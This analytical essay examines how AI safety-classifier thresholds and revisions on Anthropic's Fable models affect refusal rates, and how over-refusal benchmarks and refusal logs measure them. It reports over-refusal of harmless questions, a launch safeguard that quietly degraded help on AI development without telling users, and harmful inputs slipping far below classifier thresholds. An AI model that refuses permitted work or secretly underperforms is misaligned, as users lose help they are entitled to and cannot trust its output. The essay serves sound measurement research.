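People outside a company can't plot its classifier's scores, but they can learn something about its traffic when the company moves the threshold. If a developer raises the threshold and the same requests keep arriving, the fall in the flag rate is the share of requests between the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic revised the safeguards on its Fable models four times between July and November 2026 and published figures for three of them. All four revisions changed more than the threshold, so the figures may partly reflect those other changes.

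### Flag rates before and after a change

Suppose a classifier flags 4,000 of 100,000 requests with its threshold at 0.30 and 1,500 with its threshold at 0.60. The 2,500 requests flagged only at the lower threshold, or 2.5% of the traffic, have scores between 0.30 and 0.60. These counts don't show where in that range the scores lie.

It also requires both flag rates. If a developer announced the same change only as a 62.5% drop in flags, readers would need to know that the old rate was 4% to calculate that the drop equals 2.5% of traffic.

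Retraining breaks the method because it changes the scores as well as the line. A higher threshold can only release requests, while a retrained classifier can release some and start flagging others. The invented table below has the same two flag rates as before:

| | New classifier flags | New classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Old classifier passed | 500 | 95,500 | 96,000 |
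| Total | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |

The net fall is still 2,500, but the decision changed for 3,500 requests. Some of the 3,000 released requests may never have been close to either threshold. For example, a question might score 0.90 under the old classifier and 0.02 under the new one. A developer can fill in the table by running both classifiers on the same sample of traffic.

The method also fails because users adapt. Suppose a service receives 50,000 biology requests a week and blocks 45,000 of them. A new classifier would block only 6,750 of the same requests, or 85% fewer. But if biologists hear about the change and biology traffic doubles, the service will block 13,500 requests, and the measured drop will be only 70%.

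There is some evidence that users respond to blocking. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. When users leave, their flagged requests disappear from the traffic, so the flag rate can fall even when the classifier stays the same.

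### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them to be cautious. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

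The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the Sonnet 4.5 classifiers' 0.05% flag rate because it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If every session had 40 requests, 5% of sessions could correspond to anything from 0.125% to 5% of requests, depending on how many requests were flagged in each of those sessions. Fable 5's classifiers also covered many more subjects than Sonnet 4.5's.

A count of fallbacks would have missed one launch safeguard in its original form. Fable 5 gave weaker help with developing frontier language models, including work on training pipelines and chip designs, without telling the user. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Anthropic then revised the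 model's system card (its published safety and capability assessment) to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

### Which subjects the launch margin covered

An average over all sessions hides large differences between subjects. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The questions came from MMLU, a standard academic test, and were the first 15 in each of eight subjects. A script recorded whether each one produced an answer or a policy error. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

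| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes and one on how long muscles take to rebuild phosphocreatine after exercise. Few informed people would object to answering either, so these blocks resulted from the safety margin rather than from borderline requests.

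Fifteen questions per subject are enough to show that the classifier blocks biology more often than mathematics. With 15 blocks out of 15, the true rate for similar questions is probably at least 82%, and with none out of 15 it is probably at most 18%. But 15 questions per subject are too few to support the test's main comparison, that the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology. Of the 30 questions in those two subjects, four got through, all in virology. If both subjects had the same true rate, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and with eight subjects there are many pairs in which a difference like this could appear by chance.

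The overall rate of 36% depends entirely on the choice of subjects. A test made up of mathematics alone would have given 0%. To apply the results to traffic, a researcher would weight each subject by how often people ask about it. In an invented service where 1% of requests resemble the biology questions, 0.5% the chemistry questions and 1.5% the medical ones, and where the classifier passes everything else, it would block

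1% × 15/15 + 0.5% × 9/15 + 1.5% × 8/15 = 2.1%

of requests. A block rate of 36% on the test and a fallback in under 5% of sessions are therefore compatible.

Benchmark companies found the same unevenness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%.

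Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the score only on questions that Opus had answered correctly, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's general index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A science tutor using Fable 5 would therefore have run into the safeguards often, while a company using it for work like that in the general index would hardly have noticed them.

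Subject labels are too coarse to predict refusals. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, but there were no refusals on the computer security questions in the MMLU test. The MMLU questions are about concepts, while the cyber classifier may respond mainly to code and practical tasks.

### The new cyber classifier in July

Fable 5 was suspended after a report of a way around its safeguards, and it returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't say how often this happens.

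Some users believed that the returning model itself was weaker. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmark company took only a day to find that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, measured the effect on its own tests. On its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If Fable 5 would have scored 64.8% without the new classifier, and a share q of tasks went to Opus instead, then

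64.8 − q(64.8 − 45.3) = 54.8

and q is about 51%. This is a rough figure. It assumes that the rerouted tasks were as hard as the rest, that Opus did as well after taking over a task as it does alone, and that chance played no part in the difference between the two runs. Even a quarter of tasks would be a very high rate for ordinary programming work.

Scores on Mercor's professional-services tasks hardly changed, so one revision to the boundary affected a large share of the requests in one kind of work and almost none in another.

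### The biology revision in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, to exempt benign uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the largest difference on everyday questions, such as those about lab results or symptoms.

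If the new classifier flagged nothing that the old one had passed, 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks became allowed and 15 stayed blocked. Those 15 include harmful requests, dual-use research and requests that still fall within the safety margin. Most of the biology requests that Fable 5 blocked before the revision were therefore ones that Anthropic later considered safe to answer.

Anthropic later described the result more narrowly. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the 85% drop to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, not to all biology fallbacks. The two descriptions agree only if such requests made up nearly all biology fallbacks. If they made up 80% and the number of other fallbacks stayed the same, total biology fallbacks would have fallen by 68%.

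A footnote to the August announcement reportedly puts the fall in fallbacks of every kind at about 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own products. These four figures are less well attested than the 85%. If they are right, and biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product while other fallbacks stayed the same, dividing each figure by 85% gives the share of earlier fallbacks that concerned biology:

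| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied share about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 8% |

The pattern is plausible, since people ask a chatbot about their health and a coding agent about their code. The figure for the Claude Platform may also reflect how Anthropic counts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the API at launch refused flagged requests unless the developer had switched on the fallback, so a count of fallbacks could leave out many flagged requests on the platform.

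### An upper bound for Claude.ai

The launch figure and the August figure together give a rough limit on how many Claude.ai sessions the biology revision affected. Suppose that 5% of Claude.ai sessions had a fallback just before the revision, that each of these had exactly one, and that fallbacks then fell by 67%. The share of sessions that no longer had a fallback would be

5% × 0.67 = 3.35%

or about one session in 30. A version that doesn't depend on the footnote assumes that every fallback concerned biology, which gives 5% × 0.85 = 4.25%.

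None of the assumptions is secure. The launch figure is an average over all products, so the rate on Claude.ai could have been above 5%. The figure also dates from June, before the July classifier began flagging more coding requests. If the true rate in early August was 8%, the same calculation would give 5.4%, and the bound would not hold.

The assumption of one fallback per session matters because fallbacks probably cluster within sessions. If five sessions have four fallbacks each, a change that removes 13 of the 20 might clear three sessions completely, or it might leave at least one fallback in all five.

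Even a reliable figure would cover everything between the old boundary and the new one, which is different from the band share because many of those requests may have scored far above the old threshold. But it does show how much the developer's choice of boundary matters. The classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 looked for a narrow set of weapons-related content, and few exchanges came close to being flagged. Fable 5's first biology boundary fell among ordinary questions about health and schoolwork, which are far more common. More questions could therefore fall near a boundary without becoming any more dangerous.

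### Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Later in the same announcement, it reported that Claude Code users had an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. These are different measures, because an intervention is any action by the safeguards, whether or not it is a mistake.

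Part of the fall came from a change of policy. In June, Anthropic gave finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that its classifiers were meant to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to find vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits. Blocking a request to find them, which was correct under the old policy, is now a false positive. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were for finding vulnerabilities, and the new safeguards let through these and 20 others. Interventions would fall by 60%, but only a third of that fall would come from a more accurate classifier.

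The August biology update mostly allowed questions that hardly anyone considers dangerous, but some of the cyber requests this revision released were probably borderline. A request to search a program for vulnerabilities is dual-use, because the results could help a defender fix the flaws or an attacker exploit them.

The remaining safeguards still affected benchmark results. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards affecting tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If the gap is real, the safeguards intervened in at least 5.1% of the tasks, since each intervention can cause at most one task to fail.

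But the gap may be partly noise. For a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If the error is similar here, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, which is as large as the gap.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, and w is the share of earlier blocks that concerned cybersecurity, then

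60w + 40(1 − w) = 55

so w is 0.75. About three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks on these products would have concerned cybersecurity. That fits the earlier revisions, since by then Anthropic had already removed most of the biology fallbacks.

Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the company did more than raise a threshold. If the classifier's scores stay the same, raising the threshold only releases requests, usually including some harmful ones. Cutting blocks by more than half without losing robustness therefore requires a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Many of the released requests probably now score well below the threshold, so their number is a poor guide to how many requests lie near the new boundary.

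Multiplying what remained after each reduction gives a rough estimate of the overall change. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in August and by another 40% in November, 9% of the launch level remained (0.15 × 0.60). For cybersecurity, two falls of 60% would leave 16% of the level under the July classifier. These estimates are rough because Anthropic didn't measure each step on the same mix of traffic. The September cyber figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figures cover three products. The percentages are also relative, so they can't be used to work out what share of sessions still has a fallback.

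The boundary differs between models as well as over time. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 and never on biology requests, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. The same question about cell cultures could therefore be close to the boundary on one model and far from any boundary on another.

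### The wide margin and its critics

Anthropic expected the launch margin to frustrate people and gave several reasons for setting it. It had found in tests that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Useful and dangerous research can also look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Skilled attackers can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

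A wide margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a wide margin makes it more likely that this behaviour is harmless and was blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Falling back to Opus also inconveniences users less than a refusal, because most people still get a competent answer.

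Critics point to work that the safeguards interrupted. Security researchers quoted in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, complained that the filters reacted to keywords and that simple tasks such as analysing code triggered them. Some considered the model unusable for their purposes. The MMLU test adds that a block appeared in Claude Code as an error, and that one such error can halt a whole job when several agents work together. Evaluators could not count on the model's scores staying the same, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

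Both sides can be right about the facts because they weigh different harms. If one harmful answer is as bad as a million mistaken fallbacks, it makes sense to block a request whose chance of being harmful is only slightly above one in a million. That reasoning can justify blocking much of professional microbiology, but not a question about giraffes, which carries almost no risk. Anthropic can defend blocks like the giraffe one only on the grounds that its classifier in June could not yet separate schoolwork from weapons research reliably enough.

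The August revision supports the critics on one point. The retrained classifier still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research, so most of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary for safety once a better classifier existed. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic could have had that classifier ready two months earlier. The complaints rarely include the total number of requests, and a few hundred experts could be frustrated at almost any overall block rate.

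For professional researchers, the revisions changed much less than the percentages suggest. After August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Unless they obtain verified access to Mythos, professionals in these fields will still have many of their requests blocked, even if those requests account for few of the service's sessions.

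## What over-refusal tests can and cannot say about frequency

Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy allows. To measure it, researchers send a model harmless prompts that look harmful and report the percentage it refuses. On one well-known test, Opus 5 refused 23.6% of the prompts. That is the chance that it refuses a prompt of that type, but the tests provide no information about how often real users send such prompts.

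### How researchers choose the prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first test made to measure over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, worded to resemble unsafe requests. The earlier question about killing orphaned processes would fit among them. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. Its harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, has about 1,300 prompts that a language model rewrote and several moderation systems then filtered, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026). FalseReject's test set has 1,187 human-labeled prompts in 46 categories.

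Some newer tests also select prompts by how models respond to them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses Wikipedia to generate harmless questions near the safety boundary, then tries them on a panel of models. If a fraction p of the panel handles a question correctly, the question's separability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the models succeed and 0 when all succeed or all fail. Separability has the largest weight of the four selection criteria. This makes sense for ranking models, because a question that every model answers can't separate them. But most real requests are probably ones that every model answers, so this selection leaves out most ordinary traffic.

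The choice of prompts has a large effect on the score. In August 2026 Jordan sent eight sets of harmless prompts to Opus 5, each prompt once:

| Test set | Prompts | Blocked by the classifier | Refused by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
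| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| EvoRefuse | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% |

The average over all 5,914 prompts is about 14%. It would be about 5% without OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, which supply 42% of the prompts. Neither average describes real traffic, because each test set is weighted by its size.

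PHTest also has a set of prompts labelled controversial. Opus 5 refused 15.4% of them, about three times its rate for the harmless prompts. All six models Jordan tested refused the controversial prompts more often, but still answered most of them. A prompt that people find debatable is therefore not necessarily close to a model's decision boundary.

### From a test score to a share of traffic

The weighting applied earlier to the MMLU results works for any over-refusal test. Let P(kind) be the fraction of traffic that consists of one kind of request, and P(refusal | kind) the chance that the service turns away a request of that kind. If the kinds don't overlap and together cover all traffic, then

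P(refusal) = sum over kinds of P(kind) × P(refusal | kind)

An over-refusal test estimates P(refusal | kind) for one kind of request. P(kind) has to come from production traffic.

Suppose prompts like those in OR-Bench-Hard make up 0.1% of a service's traffic. If Opus 5 refused them at its test rate of 23.6%, they would add about 0.024 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, or 236 refusals per million requests. With the same test score, they would add 24 per million if they made up 0.01% of traffic, and 2,360 if they made up 1%.

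The next table extends the example to a whole service. The refusal rates in the first three rows come from Jordan's tests of Opus 5, and all the other inputs are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Chance of refusal | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like OR-Bench-Hard | 0.10% | 23.6% | 0.024 |
| Like XSTest | 0.50% | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| Harmful, like the StrongREJECT test | 0.05% | 97.1% | 0.049 |
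| Everything else | 99.35% | 0.01% | 0.010 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.090 |

Ordinary requests make up nearly all the traffic, so a small error in their refusal rate has a large effect on the total. If the service refused 0.1% of them instead of 0.01%, the total refusal rate would double to 0.18%. Over-refusal tests leave out ordinary requests, and a few hundred would not be enough to measure so low a rate.

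It is also hard to decide which real requests count as "like OR-Bench-Hard". Users may ask about the same subjects in less provocative words, and 23.6% would then be too high for their requests.

### Which layer refuses

Besides classifier blocks and written refusals, Jordan counted answers that a filter stopped after the model had finished them. There were only four, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on Haiku 4.5. By contrast, the input classifier accounted for 74% of the prompts that Opus 5 turned away on OR-Bench-Hard and 45% on FalseReject.

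If only written refusals count, Opus 5 has the lowest rate of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard, at 6.2%. With classifier blocks included, its rate is higher than those of GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This would be true even if all the blocks Jordan recorded for those three models came from this test. The distinction between written refusals and classifier blocks also matters to a developer who wants fewer refusals, because retraining the model would not remove the classifier's blocks.

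The classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3% of the harmful ones in StrongREJECT. It may still be able to tell harmful from harmless, because a classifier that screens for only a few subjects, such as cyberattacks, would pass most other harmful requests to the model, which refused 80.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts.

Of the classifier's 794 blocks across all ten test sets, 517 (65%) were of prompts labeled harmless. That percentage can't be applied to production traffic either, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in those sets.

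Even written refusals are difficult to count. Jordan had two other models judge each reply and counted a refusal only if both agreed. By this rule, GPT-5 mini refused in 20.9% of its replies. Searching for typical refusal phrases gives a higher rate, 32.8%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers. The same search undercounts Opus 5's refusals, finding 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally.

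### Prompts that draw mixed answers

In the pool of 7,664, Jordan found between 9 and 144 unstable prompts per model, which the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. That is 0.1% to 1.9% of the pool. Four of the six models show how the filtering worked:

| Step | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent once | 7,664 | 7,664 | 7,664 | 7,664 |
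| Refused by the model | 790 | 1,990 | 1,029 | 1,344 |
| Of these, not from the harmful sets, so sent four more times | 354 | 1,403 | 568 | 774 |
| At least three of the four replies on which both judges agree | 297 | 1,311 | 462 | 702 |
| Both answers and refusals among those replies | 30 | 144 | 9 | 105 |

Each step loses some unstable prompts. The largest loss probably comes at the start, because Jordan never resent a prompt that the model answered the first time. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with the same chance on every attempt, and the judges always agree. The chance that this procedure finds the prompt is then:

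| Chance of refusal per attempt | Refused the first time | Mixed results in four more attempts | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% | 31% |

The procedure therefore misses nearly all the prompts that a model usually answers but occasionally refuses. Its check for mixed results also excludes the first refusal, so a prompt that the model refused once and then answered four times doesn't count as mixed.

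Jordan also did not resend any prompts from the harmful sets or any that a classifier had blocked, so the counts don't show whether the classifiers are consistent.

Requiring both judges to agree removed 57 of Opus 5's 354 prompts and 106 of GPT-5.6 sol's 568. Judges tend to disagree about borderline replies, so losing these prompts matters more than losing the same number at random. For GPT-5.6 sol, the share of mixed prompts ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how Jordan treats disputed replies.

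For these reasons, 9 to 144 is an undercount of the unstable prompts in the pool. But researchers chose most of the pool's prompts to provoke refusals, so unstable prompts are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. These two errors bias an estimate for ordinary traffic in opposite directions, and the size of each is unknown.

Jordan also tested what moves a prompt away from the boundary. Most of the mixed prompts asked for something the user could put to use, such as instructions, code or a text to send. Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic and sent each version four times. For 263 of the 265, none of the replies was one that both judges called a refusal. If rewriting had made no difference, chance would have produced about 29 such cases. Sorting traffic by topic would therefore miss what decides many of these cases, which is whether the user asks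 for an explanation or for something to use.

Earlier messages also affect whether a model answers. In Jordan's main experiment, each of 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about one kind of institution, such as the airline with the worst safety culture. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these questions when they came first in a conversation, and 65.8% when they followed an exaggerated version of the same question, which it usually declined. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Over-refusal tests usually present each prompt on its own, while many real requests arrive in the middle of a conversation.

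### Searching for a model's own boundary

Wang and colleagues take a more direct approach called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. They search for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. In their over-refusal test, passing means answering a harmless prompt.

The search combines 1,500 basic requests with 52 features that make a harmless request look suspicious. A language model merges a request with up to three features into one prompt, and the model under test answers it several times. If it passes in a fraction p of the attempts, the prompt earns a reward of

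r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 if the model always passes or always fails. Requests and features that have earned high rewards get more tries. The number of features goes up when prompts are too easy and down when they are too hard.

To compare models, Wang and colleagues give each prompt a difficulty b and each model an ability a, and assume that

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

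The nine reference models' over-refusal abilities ranged from −1.27 to 0.81. For a prompt of difficulty 0, the formula gives pass rates of 22% for the weakest model and 69% for the strongest. A prompt of difficulty −1.27 would be exactly on the weakest model's boundary, while the strongest would answer it 89% of the time. Each model therefore has its own set of boundary prompts, so a count for one model doesn't apply to another.

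This p differs from SSP-Bench's p, which is a share of models. If half the models always answer a question and the other half always refuse it, the question has the highest possible separability in SSP-Bench, even though no single model varies in its response.

Wang and colleagues also composed 500 over-refusal prompts at random and sent each one 40 times to every reference model. They kept the 299 prompts (60%) that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. With 40 attempts, a measured pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the method measures instability far better than four attempts could. But the 60% does not measure how common boundary prompts are in real traffic, because the researchers built the prompts from suspicious features. The number of boundary prompts that the search finds does not measure this either, because the search aims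 for 50 per model however rare they are in real use.

### Matched prompts on sensitive subjects

For RefusalBench, which covers biological research, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 groups of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in a group have the same form but different targets: a human protein with no biosecurity warnings (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls (dual-use). "Borderline" refers to the organism's official classification, so informed people may not disagree about these requests.

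They sent each of the 141 prompts five times to 19 models in May 2026. The percentages refused varied enormously:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

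Over-refusal tests are best suited to comparisons like this. The refusal rate for benign tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while the rate for dual-use tasks was already 100% with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 refused benign tasks more often than borderline ones, which suggests that its boundary is in the wrong place for some kinds of work.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign tasks from its refusal rate on dual-use tasks. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 79 percentage points, compared with 23 for Opus 4.7. This score counts every refusal of a dual-use task as correct, although those prompts also describe legitimate research. A developer whose policy allows such research would rank the models differently.

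The benign refusal rate also depends on the type of task. The four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of benign structure-prediction tasks and 83.6% of benign enzyme-design tasks. By the formula above, a laboratory that sends 80% structure prediction and 20% enzyme design would have 25% of its benign tasks refused. If the proportions were reversed, 69% would be refused.

Refusal rates also depend on the operator's instructions to the model. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of these instructions on a sample of 36 prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the three other models varied by 27 to 87 points. So even P(refusal | kind) is not a fixed property of a model, and an estimate from a test may be badly wrong for a service with different instructions.

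*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes that read a model's internal numbers, like the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. The tests used matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. For example, one request could be about spreading malicious software and the other about analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained a probe for each of five open models on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. At these thresholds the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, which on its own would suggest that they almost never over-refuse, but they blocked between 69% and 99% of the 70 harmless requests in the main set of pairs.

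The probes scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. But the harmless request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold worked well. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds using the matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

Schwarz also trained new classifiers on the matched pairs for three of the models, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Many of the requests were therefore hard for the first probes because of how Schwarz had trained those probes, not because the text left the purpose unclear. Schwarz labelled the pairs by hand, and a language model that separately judged the 900 requests in all four sets agreed with 94% of the labels. Few of the requests are likely to be genuinely borderline.

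Schwarz states that the pairs are synthetic and give no estimate for natural traffic. By the formula, if legitimate requests of this kind made up 0.1% of a service's traffic, the worst probe would wrongly block about 0.1% of all requests because of them. On a tool for security researchers where they made up 30%, it would wrongly block almost 30%.

### Refusals in real conversation logs

Researchers can also count refusals in real conversations, which avoids hand-picked prompts if the sample is random. The available studies had other aims, and most of their samples are not random.

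Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled the first replies of 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to study how users react to a refusal. The analysis covers only conversations whose opening message had a moderation score above 0.01, and some of the WildChat samples deliberately oversample such messages. The 68% refusal rate for Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, is therefore a share of these riskier messages, not of all traffic.

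In logs of real use, the same model sometimes refused one prompt and answered a near-identical one. Kireyev compared such pairs, and the largest samples contained hundreds of them. Some of the prompts were exact duplicates.

Any count also depends on how many users leave after a refusal and how many try again. Thirteen of the samples, each covering one model, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In a sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, a refusal appeared to raise that chance, but the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request.

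Kireyev also cites a 2025 study in which Pasch analyzed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other answers. These win rates show how much users dislike such refusals, but not how often they receive them.

A count of safety refusals has to exclude refusals made for other reasons. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that 138 of 450 labelled programming conversations from WildChat, or 30.7%, contained an explicit refusal. The labelling rules favoured conversations in which the model did not simply supply a program, so the true rate is probably much lower. The study is also about users who expect things that the assistant may be unable to do, such as running code, and refusals for that reason have nothing to do with a safety boundary.

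A company with its own logs could combine the two kinds of evidence. It would measure the overall refusal rate on a random sample and have reviewers sort the refused requests by kind. Rearranging the earlier formula for a single kind gives

P(kind) = P(refusal) × P(kind | refusal) / P(refusal | kind)

Suppose the service refuses 0.5% of requests, and 10% of the refused requests resemble OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Dividing by the 23.6% refusal rate from the test gives an estimate that such requests make up 0.5% × 10% / 23.6%, or about 0.21%, of traffic. This method saves a great deal of labelling because the reviewers need to read only the refused requests. But it assumes that the service refuses these real requests as often as the test prompts. If it refused only 5% of them, they would make up 1% of traffic, nearly five times as much.

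## Whether the failures that testers find lie near the boundary

Over-refusal tests look for harmless requests that a service turns away. Testers also look for harmful requests that get through. Classifiers make mistakes on inputs that score far from the threshold as well as near it, so a developer who reviews only the band just below the threshold could miss some of these harmful requests. Attackers can also find failures that ordinary users would almost never reach, so a small share of traffic in the band doesn't necessarily mean few failures.

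### Harmful inputs with very low scores

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers, each built on an existing language model, and ran them on 10,000 inputs labelled as harmful. The lowest scores were far below the thresholds:

| Classifier built on | Threshold | Lowest score | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 2.5 |
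| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 7.2 |

None of these three inputs would fall within one unit of log-odds of the threshold, the band used in the earlier examples.

In a test on 200 items, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the 100 harmless ones. But the team chose the threshold using those same items, and it equals the lowest score of any harmful one. If the 10,000 inputs resemble the test items, about 1% of them should score below the threshold, so around 100 misses would not be surprising.

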